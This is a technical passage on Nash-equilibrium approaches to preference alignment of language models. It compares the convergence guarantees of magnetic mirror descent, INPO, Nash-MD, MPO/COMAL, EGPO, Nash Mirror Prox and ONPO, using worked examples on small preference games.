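How small the step size η must be for the policy to converge depends on the penalty β. Near the equilibrium of the three-response cycle with a uniform reference policy, a step size of 1 multiplies the divergence by about 1.05 per step without a penalty, 1.03 with β = 0.01, and 0.86 with β = 0.1. The divergence therefore still grows with β = 0.01, and a penalty this weak brings the policy to the equilibrium only if η is below about 0.37.

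### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, turned this idea into a general theorem for two-player zero-sum games. At each step of their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, the new policy q maximises

qᵀPp − β · KL(q ‖ μ) − (1/η) · KL(q ‖ p)

μ is called the magnet because it attracts the policy throughout training. The solution has the same form as the self-play update above, except that the step size is defined slightly differently.

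They prove that KL(p_β ‖ p) shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ at every step, provided η ≤ β/L², where the smoothness constant L limits how quickly payoffs change with the policies. This is linear last-iterate convergence, but the rate depends heavily on β. With L = 1 and the largest permitted step, the factor is 1 + β², so a hundredfold reduction in the divergence takes 463 steps at β = 0.1 and about 46,000 at β = 0.01. The increase is this large because dividing β by ten weakens the pull tenfold and also makes the largest permitted step ten times smaller.

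In a preference game, L can be the largest preference margin, which is at most one half. This reduces the two figures to 118 and about 11,500 steps but doesn't change the dependence on β.

Sokota and colleagues confirmed the exponential convergence in small games, including single rounds of a two-player version of Diplomacy with up to 50 actions per player. These games have far fewer actions than a prompt has possible responses. However, the convergence factor doesn't depend on the number of actions or on how unlikely the reference policy makes them.

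### INPO

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* applies the same update to language models. To compute it directly, a developer would need the payoff of every possible response. INPO instead samples pairs of responses from the current policy p_t, asks which of the two is better, and minimises the average of

[log(p(y_w)/p(y_l)) − ηβ log(μ(y_w)/μ(y_l)) − (1 − ηβ) log(p_t(y_w)/p_t(y_l)) − η/2]²

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. With unlimited data, the minimiser is exactly the self-play update. One judgement per pair is enough, whereas SPPO has to estimate win rates. When ηβ = 1, the term with the current policy disappears and the loss becomes the IPO loss. Smaller values of ηβ keep the policy closer to p_t.

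The INPO theorem uses step sizes that shrink as 2/(β(t + 2)) and gives

KL(p_β ‖ p_T) ≤ 32C²/(β²(T + 1))

This is the paper's stated 1/T rate. C is the larger of 1 and βB, where B comes from the assumption that training never changes a response's probability, relative to the reference policy, by more than a factor of e^B. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* objects that the INPO paper never verifies this assumption, and says that verifying it is not straightforward.

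For exact updates of a tabular policy, a short induction verifies the assumption. The spread of log[p(y)/μ(y)], its largest value minus its smallest, is zero at the start, when the policy equals μ. Each update multiplies the spread by 1 − ηβ and then adds at most η, because no two payoffs differ by more than 1. A spread of at most 1/β therefore stays at most 1/β. Because both policies' probabilities sum to one, the log-ratio can't be positive for every response or negative for every response, so its absolute value is also at most 1/β. The assumption holds with B = 1/β, and C is 1. The objection still applies to the practical algorithm, in which a neural network fits each update using a limited sample of responses.

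The theorem also undersells the exact algorithm. INPO's update is magnetic mirror descent, so with a small constant step size it converges linearly.

The language-model experiments ran for three rounds, far too few for the 1/T bound to be useful. At β = 0.1, the bound after three rounds is 640, but the divergence between p_β and the reference policy is already at most 1/(2β), or 5, since p_β can beat the reference policy by a margin of at most one half and the penalty can't exceed that margin.

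### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent. Instead of playing against itself, the policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy:

m(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 − ηβ) · μ(y)^(ηβ)

The new policy is a multiplicative weights step that starts from m and uses the payoffs against m. The algorithm needs only two models, the current one and the reference, and no earlier checkpoints. At each step,

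KL(p_β ‖ p′) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(p_β ‖ p) + 2η²

With a constant step size, the first term shrinks geometrically, but the second leaves a residual error of up to 2η/β. Lowering this residual to 0.01 at β = 0.1 requires a step size of 0.0005, and the first term then takes about 92,000 steps to shrink a hundredfold. Decreasing the step size over time removes the residual and gives a bound of 8/(β²(T + 1)).

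Part of the residual reflects actual error. With a constant step size, Nash-MD stops at a policy that satisfies the equilibrium equation with payoffs computed against the mixture instead of against the policy itself, and this policy is generally not p_β. In the three-response example with the skewed reference policy and a step size of 1, it stops at about (0.35, 0.27, 0.38), whereas p_β is about (0.36, 0.27, 0.37). The error here is very small, although the theorem allows a residual of 20.

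The following table compares the guarantees when training starts from the reference policy, using L = 1/2 and rounded figures:

| Method | Step sizes | Steps to a divergence of 0.01, β = 0.1 | Steps, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | constant | 160 | 21,000 |
| Nash-MD | shrinking | 80,000 | 8 million |
| INPO | shrinking | 320,000 | 32 million |

These are upper bounds, and much of the difference between them comes from the proofs and step sizes rather than the updates. The theorem of Sokota and colleagues shows that self-play without the mixture has last-iterate convergence for exact updates with small steps, although Munos and colleagues write that they don't expect this, even for a tabular policy.

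The mixture may still help in practice. With PaLM 2 as the judge in the summarisation experiments, the Nash-MD model with a mixture weight of 0.125 on the reference policy beat plain self-play in 59.2% of comparisons, and none of the other 13 models won more than 47.0% against it. But the implementation differs from the algorithm in the theorem. Sampling whole responses from a geometric mixture is impractical, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' logits token by token, which produces a different distribution. They also tuned the mixture weight separately from β, although in the theorem the weight depends on β. Even for the exact algorithm, the theorem would have guaranteed almost nothing, because its bound on the divergence is 12.5 at their settings of β = 0.008 and 10,000 steps.

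For policies with shared parameters, a weak penalty can also make training unstable. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study the gradient version of self-play, which is equivalent to online IPO. They prove linear last-iterate convergence with exact gradients if βm ≥ G², where G measures how much the policy changes when its parameters do, and m measures how steep the objective is when the policy is not yet a best reply. Below that threshold, their proof fails and training may be unstable, because the best reply can move faster than the policy can follow. Adding a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy removes the condition.

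### What the penalty costs

A game with only two responses shows the bias most clearly. Suppose that people prefer A to B with probability 0.6, and that the reference policy answers A 10% of the time. The only original equilibrium is to always answer A. The payoff of A exceeds that of B by 0.1 whatever the opponent does, so the regularised equilibrium multiplies the reference odds of one to nine by exp(0.1/β):

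| β | Probability of A | Win rate of "always answer A" against p_β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 57.7% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 55.5% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 50.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 50.0% |

For any β above about 0.046, the policy gives the less popular answer more than half the time. More training does not change this, because the algorithm has already converged to its target policy.

In a larger game, the bias depends on which responses the opponent uses. Since p_β is an equilibrium of the penalised game, "always answer y" can beat it in the original game by a margin of at most

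β · log(1/μ(y))

With β = 0.01, a response that the reference policy gives 10% of the time can beat the regularised equilibrium by at most 0.023. For a response with a reference probability of e^(−100), the limit is 1, which is no restriction. So the equilibrium is hard to beat with responses that the reference policy is reasonably likely to produce, but it may lose badly to one that the reference policy almost never produces.

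Lowering β reduces the bias but slows convergence. In the theorem of Sokota and colleagues, halving β roughly quadruples the number of steps.

### Whether the bias is misalignment

Wang and colleagues treat this bias as a serious flaw. They describe methods that converge to the regularised equilibrium as "failing to accurately reflect true human preferences" and say that such approximations result in misalignment. Later in the paper, they say only that the deviation could cause misalignment. The two-response example partly supports them. Most people prefer A, but with β = 0.1 the policy usually answers B because the starting model did.

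Munos and colleagues include the penalty deliberately because, as in RLHF, a learned preference model is likely to be most accurate on the kind of text the reference policy generates. The reference policy may also be known to be safe. Tiapkin and colleagues treat staying close to it as part of the goal, in which case p_β is the right answer and there is no bias to remove.

The preference model that Munos and colleagues trained agreed with human raters on only about 78% of a set of high-confidence test comparisons. Suppose that the 60% preference for A in the example is an error, and that 60% of people actually prefer B. The original equilibrium of the learned game still always answers A, so "always answer B" beats it 60% of the time. The same opponent beats the regularised equilibrium only 52.3% of the time at β = 0.1, but 59.4% of the time at β = 0.02, so a weak penalty offers little protection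 here.

But the penalty is a crude safeguard, because it depends only on how often the reference policy gives a response, not on how accurately the preference model judges that response. The reference policy might rarely answer A because A is strange text that no rater has seen, or because the starting model isn't yet good at the task. In the second case, the penalty holds back the improvement that training is supposed to produce.

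The direct experimental evidence is limited. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* compares INPO with and without the reference penalty on three benchmarks, using two sources of preference labels. The penalised version scored slightly higher in all six comparisons. With the preference model, for example, it scored 37.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, compared with 36.5% without the penalty. Each score has a standard error of about two percentage points. Both versions limit movement away from the current policy and ran for only three rounds, so neither had much opportunity to drift.

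It seems too strong to call the bias misalignment in general, because the original equilibrium of a learned preference model may not reflect people's preferences either. The size of the bias also depends on β. With β = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, the policy in the two-response example would answer A more than 99.99% of the time. With a preference of 60% and a penalty this weak, the policy favours the less popular response only if the reference policy gives it more than about 270,000 times as often as the other. The dispute is therefore mostly about responses that the reference policy almost never writes. An original equilibrium may depend on these responses, and the preference model has probably seen few examples of them.

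A developer who trusts the preference model on such responses has reason to want the original game's equilibrium. Wang and colleagues try to reach it by repeatedly resetting the reference policy instead of making β very small.

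## Reaching the original equilibrium by moving the reference policy

Weakening the penalty brings the regularised equilibrium closer to the original one but slows convergence. The alternative is to keep the penalty and move the reference policy:

1. Solve the regularised game for the current reference policy.
2. Make the solution the new reference policy.
3. Repeat.

Two papers from October 2024 applied this scheme to language models. Wang and colleagues call their algorithm Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), and Liu and colleagues call theirs Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm (COMAL). Each pass through the list is a round, which contains an inner loop of many self-play steps.

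Take the two-response example again, in which 60% of people prefer A to B and the starting model answers A 10% of the time. With β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of A by e, about 2.7:

| Rounds completed | Probability of A | Win rate of "always answer A" against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 59.0% |
| 1 | 23% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 45% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 69% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 86% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 94% | 50.6% |

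A single round with β = 0.02 would also reach 94%, because A has the same advantage over B against every opponent. The two routes differ in cost. Liu and colleagues prove that each inner step multiplies the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ/2, for step sizes η up to β/(β² + 0.5). If every inner loop has to reduce this divergence a hundredfold, the bound gives:

| β | Rounds to reach 94% | Inner steps per round | Total steps |
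|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 11,520 | 11,520 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 468 | 2,340 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 26 | 650 |

By this worst-case measure, many rounds with a strong penalty are much cheaper than one round with a weak penalty.

### Why every round moves inwards

The scheme is a form of the proximal-point method. To minimise a function, this method repeatedly minimises that function plus a penalty on the distance from the current point. Liu and colleagues take their version from a 2004 paper by Arkadi Nemirovski, and note that researchers had already used it to find equilibria of zero-sum games and to train game-playing AI.

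In the preference game, one round takes the reference policy p to a new policy p′ that satisfies

p′(y) = p(y) · exp(u′(y)/β) / Z

where u′(y) is the margin by which "always answer y" beats p′. This is the multiplicative weights update with a step size of 1/β, except that the payoffs are measured against the new policy instead of the old one. Since p′ appears on both sides, the developer can't compute it directly and needs the inner loop to find it.

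Using the new policy's payoffs reverses the outward drift of plain self-play. For any original equilibrium p*, taking logarithms and averaging over p* gives the same formula as before:

KL(p* ‖ p′) − KL(p* ‖ p) = log Z − p*ᵀPp′/β

In plain self-play, log Z can't be negative, because the payoffs average to zero under the old policy. Here they average to zero under the new one. Averaging log[p′(y)/p(y)] = u′(y)/β − log Z over p′ therefore gives log Z = −KL(p′ ‖ p), and so

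KL(p* ‖ p′) = KL(p* ‖ p) − KL(p′ ‖ p) − p*ᵀPp′/β

The last term can't raise the divergence, since no policy beats p*. Each round therefore brings the policy closer to every original equilibrium, by at least KL(p′ ‖ p), unless the policy has stopped moving. Wang and colleagues prove the same inequality in their appendix for a general family of penalties. The inequality holds for any reference policy that gives every response positive probability, so a poor solution in one round doesn't stop the next round from making progress. It also holds for any β, so developers can adjust the penalty between rounds without having to shrink it over time, as Liu and colleagues point out.

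In the three-response cycle with margins of 0.4 and β = 0.1, exact rounds give:

| Rounds completed | A | B | C | Duality gap | KL divergence from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.0566 |
| 1 | 0.358 | 0.273 | 0.368 | 0.068 | 0.0088 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.358 | 0.033 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.324 | 0.341 | 0.335 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |

The policy still circles the equilibrium, but each round removes about 84% of the remaining divergence, or about half when the margins are 1/6.

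### What the two papers prove

Both papers prove that the policy converges to an original equilibrium as the number of rounds goes to infinity, provided that every inner loop finds its regularised equilibrium exactly. Neither theorem gives a rate. Wang and colleagues argue that as long as the divergence stays above some positive level, each round must reduce it by at least a fixed amount, so it can't stay above that level forever. They don't determine the size of that amount, so their proof doesn't show how fast the policy converges.

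The linear convergence rate mentioned in the abstract of the MPO paper comes from magnetic mirror descent and describes how fast each inner loop approaches its own regularised equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues' theorem requires an original equilibrium that gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. The two-response example violates this requirement because its only equilibrium gives B zero probability. Almost any language model violates it too, since it gives some probability to gibberish, and a response that loses to all others can't be part of an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues' theorem and the KL formula above don't need this assumption, so it seems to simplify the COMAL proof rather than reflect a real limit on the method.

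Liu and colleagues describe COMAL as the first algorithm for language-model alignment with a proof of last-iterate convergence to an original equilibrium. Their paper is dated 31 October 2024. The MPO paper had appeared earlier that month and makes the same claim for its own algorithm, but COMAL's comparison table doesn't include MPO. The two algorithms are the same when their inner problems are solved exactly, so priority has little bearing on which one to use.

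There is also a simple rate for the average policy. The update formula implies that log p(y) rises by at least u′(y)/β in every round. Adding this up over N exact rounds shows that the average of the N solutions has a gap of at most

2β · log(1/μ(y)) / N

where μ is the starting model and y is the best opponent's response. If μ(y) is e^(−100) and β is 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after 200 rounds. Even for an algorithm designed to make averaging unnecessary, the average is easier to analyse.

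### When the inner loop is only approximate

In practice, the inner loop finds only an approximate solution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when the policy has reached the regularised equilibrium, so their algorithm changes the reference policy after a fixed number of inner steps. They also state a convergence theorem for this version, but in the proof they let the number of inner steps go to infinity.

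The theorem can't hold for every fixed number of inner-loop steps. Each inner loop starts at the reference policy, where the penalty is zero, so its first step is an ordinary multiplicative weights update. If the reference policy changes after every step, the scheme is therefore plain self-play, which moves away from the equilibrium of the three-response cycle. In a linear approximation near that equilibrium, with β = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the policy gets closer to it from round to round only if each round has at least 18 steps.

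The version of MPO for language models has a more serious problem. To save memory, Wang and colleagues use one frozen copy of the model as both the reference policy and the opponent, and replace it with the current policy at the end of each round. The inner loop then no longer solves a game. It looks for the best penalised reply to the old policy, and for a tabular policy with exact updates that reply is

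p′(y) = p(y) · exp(u(y)/β) / Z

with payoffs u measured against the old policy p. This is plain multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/β. Stopping the inner loop early only makes the step smaller. The drift proof therefore applies to this version, and the last-iterate theorem doesn't. In the three-response cycle with β = 0.1, one round from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) leads to about (0.39, 0.07, 0.53) and raises the divergence from 0.057 to 0.297, while an exact solution of the regularised game lowers it to 0.009. In the two-response example the two versions agree, so the frozen opponent does no harm there.

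The practical version of COMAL described by Liu and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because its inner loop uses INPO, whose opponent is always the current policy.

Later papers disagree about MPO's convergence rate. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* lists MPO as converging to the original equilibrium "Asymptotically", meaning without a specific bound. Chen and colleagues, who include all three EGPO authors, list MPO's last iterate as reaching a gap of δ in on the order of 1/δ² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

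A theorem in the MPO paper's appendix matches the second entry. It bounds the gap after N rounds by a constant times 1/√N, even when the inner problems are solved only approximately, so reaching a gap of δ takes on the order of 1/δ² rounds. The proof requires the accuracy of the inner loops to improve as a power of N. Because the inner loops converge linearly, this multiplies the number of steps by only a logarithmic factor.

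However, the theorem assumes a smooth penalty function, and its proof uses squared Euclidean distance. The proof relies on the regularised equilibrium moving no further than the reference policy does, which holds with that penalty. The function that generates the KL penalty isn't smooth, because its slope grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. The rate therefore applies to a Euclidean variant of MPO, which is difficult to implement for a neural network. The EGPO paper's "Asymptotically" is a better description of MPO with a KL penalty. Even the Euclidean rate is slow. With a constant of one, reducing the gap to 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds.

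### How many original equilibria there are

The equilibrium is always unique in the regularised game, but not always in the original game. Wang and colleagues claim that it is unique, but their appendix proves this only for the regularised game. The equilibria of the original game form a convex set, because if no response beats policy p and none beats policy q, then none beats a mixture of the two. The original game therefore has either one equilibrium or infinitely many.

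Chen and colleagues make nearly the opposite claim, that general preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. Whether this is true depends on what "typically" means. If every preference margin were drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium would be unique with probability one. But people can say the same thing in many ways. Suppose that response A in the three-response cycle comes in two wordings that people regard as interchangeable. Then any policy that gives B and C probability one third each and divides the remaining third between the two wordings is an original equilibrium. Because such redundancy is common in language, Chen and colleagues are probably closer to the truth.

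The mistake doesn't damage the MPO theorem, because the proof measures the distance to the nearest equilibrium in the whole set. It does raise the question of which equilibrium the policy reaches. Interchangeable wordings always have equal payoffs, so exact rounds never change the ratio of their probabilities. If the starting model gives the first wording three times the probability of the second, the final policy gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/12. More generally, if some original equilibrium gives every response positive probability, exact rounds converge to the same original equilibrium that the solution of a single regularised game approaches as β shrinks to zero. This is a reasonable outcome for a developer, because training changes the behaviour people care about and leaves the model's other behaviour alone.

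### What it costs to move the reference

The scheme is a nested optimisation with up to three levels. COMAL has an outer loop of rounds and an inner loop of INPO steps, and each INPO step is a minimisation over fresh comparisons. Under Liu and colleagues' bound, five rounds with β = 0.1 could require 2,340 such minimisations. The EGPO paper objects that in practice developers can take only a few gradient steps on each one, and that the resulting errors accumulate and affect the final convergence.

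How much the errors accumulate depends on the game. If errors change each log-probability by at most ε per round, they can add at most ε to the divergence in that round. Near the equilibrium of the three-response cycle with β = 0.1, each round also removes about 84% of the divergence, so the total levels off at about 1.2ε. However, nothing corrects errors in the ratio between interchangeable wordings. With a fixed reference policy, the penalty would pull this ratio back to its original value, but here each new reference policy keeps the ratio from the last round, so it can drift arbitrarily far over many rounds.

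Responses that the starting model rarely writes also take many rounds to become likely. In the two-response example, if the starting model answers A with probability e^(−100) and β = 0.1, A takes 100 rounds to become as likely as B. Wang and colleagues ran three or four rounds of self-play in their language-model experiments. With a strong penalty, a run that short will usually end far from the original equilibrium if that equilibrium relies on responses the starting model almost never writes.

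The developer also loses the fixed anchor. In one regularised game, the equilibrium can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^(1/β) relative to the starting model. After N rounds the limit is e^(N/β), so the penalty restricts how far the policy moves in each round but not in total. In the two-response example, five rounds with β = 0.1 lead to the same policy as a single regularised game with β = 0.02, so they offer just as little protection if the preference model wrongly favours A.

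The number of rounds therefore controls regularisation, as β does. A developer can stop early, or have human raters test each new reference policy and keep the old one if the new one is worse. Either choice gives some protection against errors in the preference model, but loses the guarantee of reaching the original equilibrium.

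## Optimistic and extragradient updates

Each exact round of the moving-reference scheme uses payoffs against the policy it will produce, so finding that policy requires an inner loop. Extragradient and optimistic updates replace the inner loop with an estimate of the payoffs against the new policy.

### How a forecast damps the rotation

An extragradient update first takes an ordinary multiplicative weights step from the current policy p to a trial policy q. It then goes back to p and repeats the step with the payoffs against q:

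q(y) = p(y) · exp(η u(y)) / Z₁

p′(y) = p(y) · exp(η v(y)) / Z₂

where u(y) and v(y) are the margins by which "always answer y" beats p and q. Training continues from p′.

In the three-response cycle with margins of 0.4, a step size of 1 gives:

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy p | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0566 |
| Trial policy q | 0.499 | 0.226 | 0.276 | 0.0591 |
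| Payoff against q | −0.020 | −0.089 | 0.109 | |
| New policy p′ | 0.491 | 0.229 | 0.280 | 0.0542 |

A plain step leaves the probability of A, which is overused, almost unchanged, but the trial policy answers C more often. Since C beats A, A's payoff against the trial policy is negative, so the second step lowers A's probability.

The drift formula shows that this works in general. For an original equilibrium p* that uses every response, the KL divergence changes by log Z₂, where Z₂ is now the average of exp(η v) under p. The trial policy beats p by about η times the variance of the payoffs, so the average of v under p is negative. For small steps this gives

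log Z₂ ≈ −η² · variance + (η²/2) · variance = −(η²/2) · variance

Plain self-play drifts outwards by (η²/2) times the variance. The extragradient step moves inwards by the same amount.

An optimistic update makes its forecast from the last two payoffs, so it needs only one payoff calculation per step:

p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) · exp(η[2u_t(y) − u_{t−1}(y)])

If the payoffs change by the same amount in the next step as in the last, the term in square brackets equals the next payoff.

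Near the equilibrium of the three-response cycle, each update rotates the policy's deviation and rescales it. Write ω = 0.4η/√3. A plain step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + ω²), and an extragradient step multiplies it by √(1 − ω² + ω⁴). The same linear approximation gives the other figures in this table:

| Update | Change in distance per step, η = 1 | Steps to cut the distance tenfold, η = 1 | Same, η = 0.1 | Converges for η below |
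|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +2.6% | never | never | no step size |
| Extragradient | −2.6% | 89 | 8,600 | 4.3 |
| Optimistic | −2.9% | 80 | 8,600 | 2.5 |
| Exact proximal round, β = 1/η | −2.6% | 89 | 8,600 | any step size |

Two multiplicative weights steps therefore do almost as well here as solving the inner problem fully. However, the inward movement is proportional to η², so dividing the step size by ten makes convergence about a hundred times slower. A KL penalty pulls inwards in proportion to η, which is one reason to combine it with a forecast.

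### EGPO and Nash Mirror Prox

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* does this. Zhou, Fazel and Du simplified a 2021 algorithm for penalised two-player games, using the symmetry of the preference game to train one policy instead of two. The exact update is

log q(y) = (1 − ηβ) log p(y) + ηβ log μ(y) + η u(y) + constant

log p′(y) = (1 − ηβ) log p(y) + ηβ log μ(y) + η v(y) + constant

The first line is self-play on the penalised game, and the second repeats it with the trial policy's payoffs. Their theorem for exact updates is

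KL(p_β ‖ p_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(p_β ‖ p₀)

provided that η is at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. This is linear last-iterate convergence to the regularised equilibrium p_β. With three responses, the bound needs 325 steps for a hundredfold reduction at β = 0.1 and about 3,200 at β = 0.01.

When β is ten times smaller, EGPO takes ten times as many steps, while magnetic mirror descent takes a hundred times as many. EGPO's step size barely depends on β because the forecast removes the outward drift.

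The dependence on n is a much bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens. The theorem would then require a step size of about 10⁻⁹⁴, and a hundredfold reduction at β = 0.1 would take about 10⁹⁶ steps, so the guarantee, read literally, has no practical use for text.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, an earlier version of their proximal-point paper, avoid this limit. Their algorithm, Nash Mirror Prox, also computes a trial policy and then returns to the current one. In each half-step, the policy maximises its win rate minus two penalties, one of weight β for leaving the reference policy and one of weight β/λ for leaving the current policy, where λ is a learning rate. They prove that after K iterations

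KL(p_β ‖ p_K) ≤ (1 + λ)^(−K) / (2β)

for any β up to 1/2 and any λ up to 2β. The number of responses doesn't appear.

Solving the two half-steps gives the EGPO formulas, with ηβ = λ/(1 + λ). EGPO and Nash Mirror Prox are therefore the same algorithm for a tabular policy with exact updates, and their convergence factors agree because 1 − ηβ = 1/(1 + λ). Tiapkin and colleagues' theorem allows an EGPO step size of up to 2/(1 + 2β), or 1.67 at β = 0.1, whereas EGPO's own theorem allows only 0.14 with three responses.

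These are the numbers of steps that each theorem needs for a hundredfold reduction:

| Theorem | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent, any n | 118 | 11,500 |
| EGPO, n = 3 | 325 | 3,200 |
| EGPO, n = 1,000 | 92,000 | 920,000 |
| Nash Mirror Prox, any n | 26 | 233 |

Each EGPO or Nash Mirror Prox step requires two sets of payoffs, which doubles the computation per step but barely changes the comparison. Tiapkin and colleagues present independence from n as an advantage of their algorithm over EGPO. For exact updates, this advantage comes from the proof and also applies to EGPO.

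Their paper also bounds the error in every log-probability, which a KL bound doesn't do for rare responses. After 77 iterations at β = 0.1, the odds between any two responses, however rare, are within about 22% of their equilibrium value. This could matter for safety, since a harmful response may be so rare that it barely affects the KL divergence.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) covers a special case in which no forecast is necessary. It studies mirror descent on the penalised game and relates the convergence rate to how far the preferences are from an additive structure. If each margin is the difference between two scores, changing the opponent shifts every payoff by the same constant, so one full penalised reply reaches the equilibrium. The paper proves that repeated full replies still converge at a geometric rate when the non-additive part is small enough. The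 three-response cycle has no additive part, so full replies converge there only under a strong penalty.

### Reaching the original equilibrium with a small penalty

Both extragradient papers also give guarantees for the original game. EGPO's theorem assumes a uniform reference policy and sets β to ε/(4 log n), where ε is the target duality gap. The final policy then needs on the order of 1/(ηε) steps to reach that gap, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nash Mirror Prox has a similar result with no hidden factor of n. For the 10⁹⁴ responses above, its bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 360,000 iterations.

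With β fixed, a longer run never removes the bias, so the developer has to choose the accuracy before training. Halving the gap requires a new run with about half the penalty. These finite-time guarantees are useful, but they are weaker than last-iterate convergence in the usual sense, where the gap of a single run approaches zero.

A uniform reference policy is also a strange choice for text because nearly all of its responses would be gibberish. Tiapkin and colleagues recommend making it uniform over only the responses that have positive probability in some equilibrium of the original game. The guarantee still holds, but a developer who could identify these responses would already have solved much of the problem.

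### ONPO and optimistic multiplicative weights

Optimistic updates can converge to the original equilibrium without a penalty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call their version Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO) in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. Chen and colleagues analyse the optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU). Both papers describe their method using an auxiliary policy that stores the running total of payoffs. Eliminating this policy from either method gives the optimistic formula above, so ONPO and OMWU are also the same algorithm when updates are exact.

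ONPO's first theorem bounds the gap of the average policy, which falls as 1/T instead of the 1/√T of plain self-play. The printed bound is 4√D/T, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy, but this can't be right when D is large. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and the starting policy answers A with probability e^(−100), so that D is 100. At the theorem's step size of one half, the log-odds of A rise by a quarter per step. After 100 steps, A is still vanishingly rare and the average policy has a gap of almost 1, but the printed bound is 0.4. The usual regret argument gives 4D/T, which is consistent with this example. This correction doesn't change the rate in T, but it could easily make the bound ten times larger for a language model.

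Sources disagree about whether ONPO has a last-iterate guarantee because the ONPO paper changed. Its published abstract claims a linear rate for the last iterate, but the comparison tables in the EGPO paper and in Chen and colleagues' paper list "No". The February 2025 version of the ONPO paper proves only the average-iterate theorem, although its algorithm returns the last policy, so the EGPO paper's "No" was correct when it appeared the following month. In the NeurIPS 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues added a theorem that if the original equilibrium p* is unique and η is at most 1/8, then KL(p* ‖ p_t) shrinks at least as fast as C^(−t) for some constant C greater than 1.

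So the right entry is "yes, if the equilibrium is unique", a condition the abstract leaves out. The table in the later paper by Chen and colleagues still has the old answer. It also lists ONPO and OMWU as separate algorithms, with a 1/T average-iterate rate for ONPO and a linear last-iterate rate for OMWU.

The proof of the new ONPO theorem follows a 2020 result by Wei and colleagues for general two-player zero-sum games, so the mathematics isn't new. The theorem also gives no indication of how close C is to 1. Preference training typically uses only about three iterations, so neither rate matters much, and Zhang and colleagues concede that with so few iterations a uniform mixture of the policies is practical to deploy.

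### Uniqueness and full support

Chen and colleagues replace uniqueness with a condition they call full support, which requires some equilibrium of the original game to give every response positive probability. If no preference margin exceeds L and the step size is below 1/(2L), the last iterate converges linearly after a burn-in period.

The burn-in exists because multiplicative updates take many steps to make a rare response common. In the three-response cycle with η = 1, if a policy almost always answers A and C has probability e^(−20), C's probability grows by a factor of at most about e^0.4 per step. C therefore needs at least about 50 steps to become common, and by then B may have become rare. Chen and colleagues' main technical contribution is a bound on how long these swings last.

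Their condition also determines which equilibrium training reaches. The equilibrium q with the smallest KL divergence KL(q ‖ p) from the current policy p stays the same throughout the run, so the policy converges to the equilibrium that was closest at the start. The moving-reference scheme reaches the same equilibrium when each round is solved exactly.

Neither condition implies the other, as variations on the three-response cycle show:

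| Game | Unique equilibrium | Full-support equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The cycle itself | yes | yes |
| The cycle, with A in two interchangeable wordings | no | yes |
| The cycle, plus a gibberish response that loses to A, B and C | yes | no |
| The cycle, with both additions | no | no |

Real text looks most like the last row of the table. Chen and colleagues describe full support as a natural assumption, but gibberish responses violate it, as they do in the COMAL theorem. Even without gibberish, full-support equilibria are rare in random games. If the margins between n responses are independent and equally likely to favour either side, a full-support equilibrium exists with probability 1/2^(n−1) when n is odd and probability zero when n is even. For 11 responses, that is one game in 1,024.

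Non-uniqueness can be less serious when it comes from interchangeable wordings of the same response. Exact updates never change the ratio between the probabilities of such wordings, so their combined probability evolves as if they were one response. If the game has a unique equilibrium once all such wordings are merged, the theorem of Wei and colleagues still applies to the merged game, which covers the last row of the table. This argument doesn't apply when the wordings are only nearly interchangeable. If people prefer one wording of A to the other 50.1% of the time, and A's total share is one third, it takes about 6,900 steps at η = 1 to reduce the odds of the worse wording tenfold. Such slow convergence does little harm, because using the worse wording barely lowers the win rate.

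The constants limit both theorems more than the conditions do. Let ε be the smallest probability that the limiting equilibrium gives to any response, which can't exceed 1/n. In Chen and colleagues' theorem, the burn-in period grows as n²/ε⁶ and the later convergence rate is proportional to ε³. In the earlier analysis, the burn-in grows as exp(4 log(n)/ε). With ten equally likely responses, the burn-in factors are 10⁸ and 10⁴⁰, ignoring other constants. The newer bound is much better for small games, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a bound that is polynomial in n is still too large to be useful for whole responses.

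### Why old payoffs slow convergence

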